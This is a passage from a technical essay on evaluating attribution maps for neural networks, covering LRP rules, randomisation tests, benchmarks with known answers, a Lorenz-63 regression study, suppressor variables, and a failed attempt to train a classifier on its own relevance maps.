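Sixt and colleagues checked the argument on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. They randomised the weights, compared explanations of different classes, and started the backward pass from random vectors at various layers to see whether the results converged. On VGG-16, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The common setting that weights positive terms by 2 and negative terms by −1 also converged, even though it allows negative shares. Of the modified backward rules they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. They treat plain LRP as a gradient method, and it doesn't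 converge.

The original rule for HMAX resembles the positive-only rules in that all its shares below the support vector machine lie between 0 and 1. The danger is smaller in practice because HMAX has few layers and its C2 nodes usually select different windows in the image. Changing the weights at the top would change the sign and size of each window's contribution, which would visibly change the map. Within a single window, however, the rule's nearly equal shares already blur most of the differences. A deeper HMAX with heavily overlapping windows could have the same problem as the positive-only rules.

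*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partly defends modified backward rules. It argues that their maps represent the input information a network uses in its decision, and that reading them as scores for the inputs is a mistake. On this view, a positive-only map can still show what a network picked up from an image, but it would no longer show how much each part of the image contributed to the score, which was Landecker's question.

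### How much a map should change

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on a network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Their first reason is that this ranking favors noisy maps. The test often uses the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two images and is close to 1 when the patches match. The index includes a covariance term, which is zero on average if the two patches are independent noise. A method that returned a new random map every time would therefore do extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks also resemble noise, and input times gradient keeps some of that noise, so part of its good result may come from this defect.

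Their second reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the score can't depend on the grass, whatever the upper layers do. A correct map will leave that patch blank before and after randomisation.

Strongly active nodes also tend to remain important when the upper layers are random, because those layers still mostly pass on the strongest signals from below. Suppose two equally large groups of nodes are connected to a node above with random weights, and every value in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total is positive, the chance that the second group's total matches or exceeds it is about 6 per cent, according to a formula derived by Binder and colleagues.

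Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's values past the next few layers, change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also hardly changed, as one should expect if the network still computes nearly the same thing.

They conclude that the test should have only two outcomes, pass or fail. This seems right, and if so, input times gradient shouldn't be preferred over another method that passes just because its maps changed more. The case against positive-only rules still holds, since Sixt and colleagues explain how those rules lose information rather than relying only on a similarity score.

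### Tasks with known answers

A more direct approach is to build a task in which the right explanation is known, as Landecker did with his drawn shapes. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) put several objects in each picture and trained one network to identify a shape and another to identify a digit, so different objects in the same picture determined the two networks' answers. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed the original randomisation test, so its result evidently depends on the task as well as the method.

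CLEVR-XAI, a 2022 benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, also compares explanations with known evidence in an image. Such tests usually measure how much of a map falls inside the correct area. They work only if the network uses the evidence its designers intended. As Samek and colleagues point out, a network may recognise a boat partly from the water behind it, and a correct map would then highlight the water.

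*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) applied such a test to brain scans. The networks predicted a property of one brain structure, such as the volume of the hippocampus, so the researchers knew where the relevant information was. They tested four combinations of LRP rules and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The table gives the false positive rate, which measures how much the maps highlighted outside the correct region.

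| Prediction | Lowest LRP rate | Highest LRP rate | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean intensity of the pallidum | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Mean intensity of the putamen | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Volume of the caudate | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

All four combinations include a rule that treats positive and negative terms differently, so these rates are evidence against those combinations, not against contribution propagation. SmoothGrad's low rates don't show that contribution propagation is right, because averaging over noisy copies of the input can cancel fluctuations that would remain in a single input-times-gradient map.

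### The Lorenz experiment

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, published in August 2026, tested input times gradient and three LRP rules on the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known. This simple model of convection has three variables and is chaotic, so small changes in its state can grow quickly. The researchers trained a ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it reached an R² of 0.9999 (1 would be perfect).

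The equations also give the true derivative of the future state with respect to the present one. The researchers multiplied this derivative by the present state to make a reference explanation for input times gradient. They then calculated explanations for 500 states, each with three inputs and three outputs, and compared them with the reference. They made separate references for the gradient alone and for methods with an explicit baseline.

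Methods agreed well with the reference designed for their own type. With the positive-only rule left out, the sizes of their contributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, against 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Signs were less informative, because they agreed in 65 to 76 per cent of cases even with a mismatched reference, compared with 90 to 100 per cent with the matching one.

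The results also depended on the choice of LRP rule. The epsilon and γ rules had a correlation of 0.95 with input times gradient when the comparison included signs. The positive-only rule had a correlation of only 0.68, although the researchers applied it in just one layer and used the epsilon rule in the others.

This is good evidence that the network had learned much of the system's behaviour, but weaker evidence that input times gradient is the right way to divide a prediction, because the reference uses the same formula. A method that multiplied the derivative by the square of the input would probably agree just as well with a reference built from the true derivative using that formula.

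The Lorenz paper describes a synthetic benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues as a complementary approach. The benchmark avoids this circularity by using an additive function, whose terms are the known contributions. Because the function is additive, the benchmark can't test how a method divides the effect of two inputs that interact.

In the Lorenz experiment, the explanations agreed least with the references in stable regions, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well even if its derivatives are wrong. Input times gradient may have reflected those derivatives correctly, in which case the mismatch with the physics comes from the network rather than the explanation method.

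### Inputs that only cancel noise

An input can make a large contribution even if it carries no information about the class. Suppose a blood test returns x₁ = s + n, where s is 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for everyone else, and n is the instrument's error. A second sensor measures only the error, so x₂ = n. The score y = x₁ − x₂ equals s and classifies everyone correctly.

| Patient | Error n | Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Contributions |
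|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 3 | (4, 3) | 1 | (4, −3) |
| Has the disease | −3 | (−2, −3) | 1 | (−2, 3) |
| Healthy | 3 | (2, 3) | −1 | (2, −3) |
| Healthy | −3 | (−4, −3) | −1 | (−4, 3) |

The second sensor's reading is unrelated to the disease, yet it always contributes 3 or −3. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It improves a prediction by removing noise from another input.

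The example shows that an input with a large contribution need not be associated with the class in the data, although contribution maps are often read that way. It would be wrong to conclude from the first row that a sensor reading of 3 is a sign of good health. But the example does not show that the contributions misdescribe the classifier, which does subtract x₂ and would otherwise misclassify the second and third patients.

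One can design a method for the other question. PatternAttribution, one of the methods that Sixt and colleagues analyse, uses the covariance of the inputs to estimate which of them carry the signal that a node detects. It multiplies the weights w by the pattern

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix. If the four patients above are equally common, x₁ has a variance of 10, x₂ has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9. The weights are (1, −1), so Σw = (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), and x₁ receives the whole score while x₂ receives nothing. That is a good answer for a doctor looking for symptoms. For an engineer deciding whether to unplug the second sensor, it would be a disastrous one.

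The distinction matters for Landecker's hope of finding faults in training data. A photograph's background might contribute to a score because the network uses it to correct for lighting, even if the backgrounds are the same for both classes. Strong colours in the background of a map are therefore a reason to check the data by separately comparing the backgrounds of the two classes. Other researchers made that comparison for the animal photographs and found that the backgrounds differed.

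### Training a network on its own map

A map that reveals when a network relies on the background might also be used to prevent this. One researcher considered a network that is meant to tell dogs from wolves but learns to tell grass from snow, because the dogs in its training photographs stand on grass and the wolves on snow. The researcher planned to mark the animals in the training photographs and reward the network for putting its relevance inside the marked areas. Ordinary training methods can optimise relevance along with accuracy because the relevance calculation is differentiable. After training, the network would need no markings and should recognise a wolf on grass.

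The attempt failed. On a smaller task based on handwritten digits, the network learned to satisfy the relevance measure without solving the problem the measure was supposed to represent. The researcher reported no figures and did not explain how the network did this, so we can't tell whether a different measure or more careful training would have worked.

It is easy to construct a network that would get away with this under input times gradient. Let a be the brightness of the animal, which is 1 in every photograph, and let b describe the background, with 2 for snow and −1 for grass. The score is

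y = max(a − 10·max(1 − b, 0), 0) − max(a − 10·max(b, 0), 0)

On snow, the first term equals a and the second is zero, so the score is 1. On grass, the first term is zero and the second equals a, so the score is −1. The background alone determines the answer, but a small change in b has no effect in either case, so the score's derivative with respect to b is zero, and so is b's contribution. A map of either photograph therefore assigns the entire score to the animal, 1 on snow and −1 on grass.

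This is an extreme case of the max rule leaving out the inputs' part in choosing the winners. The map conserves the score and would fully pass a test of whether it falls inside the animal. Randomising the weights would usually change it. A removal test would expose the problem, because setting b to zero in the snow photograph changes the score from 1 to −1, although the map gives the background no contribution.
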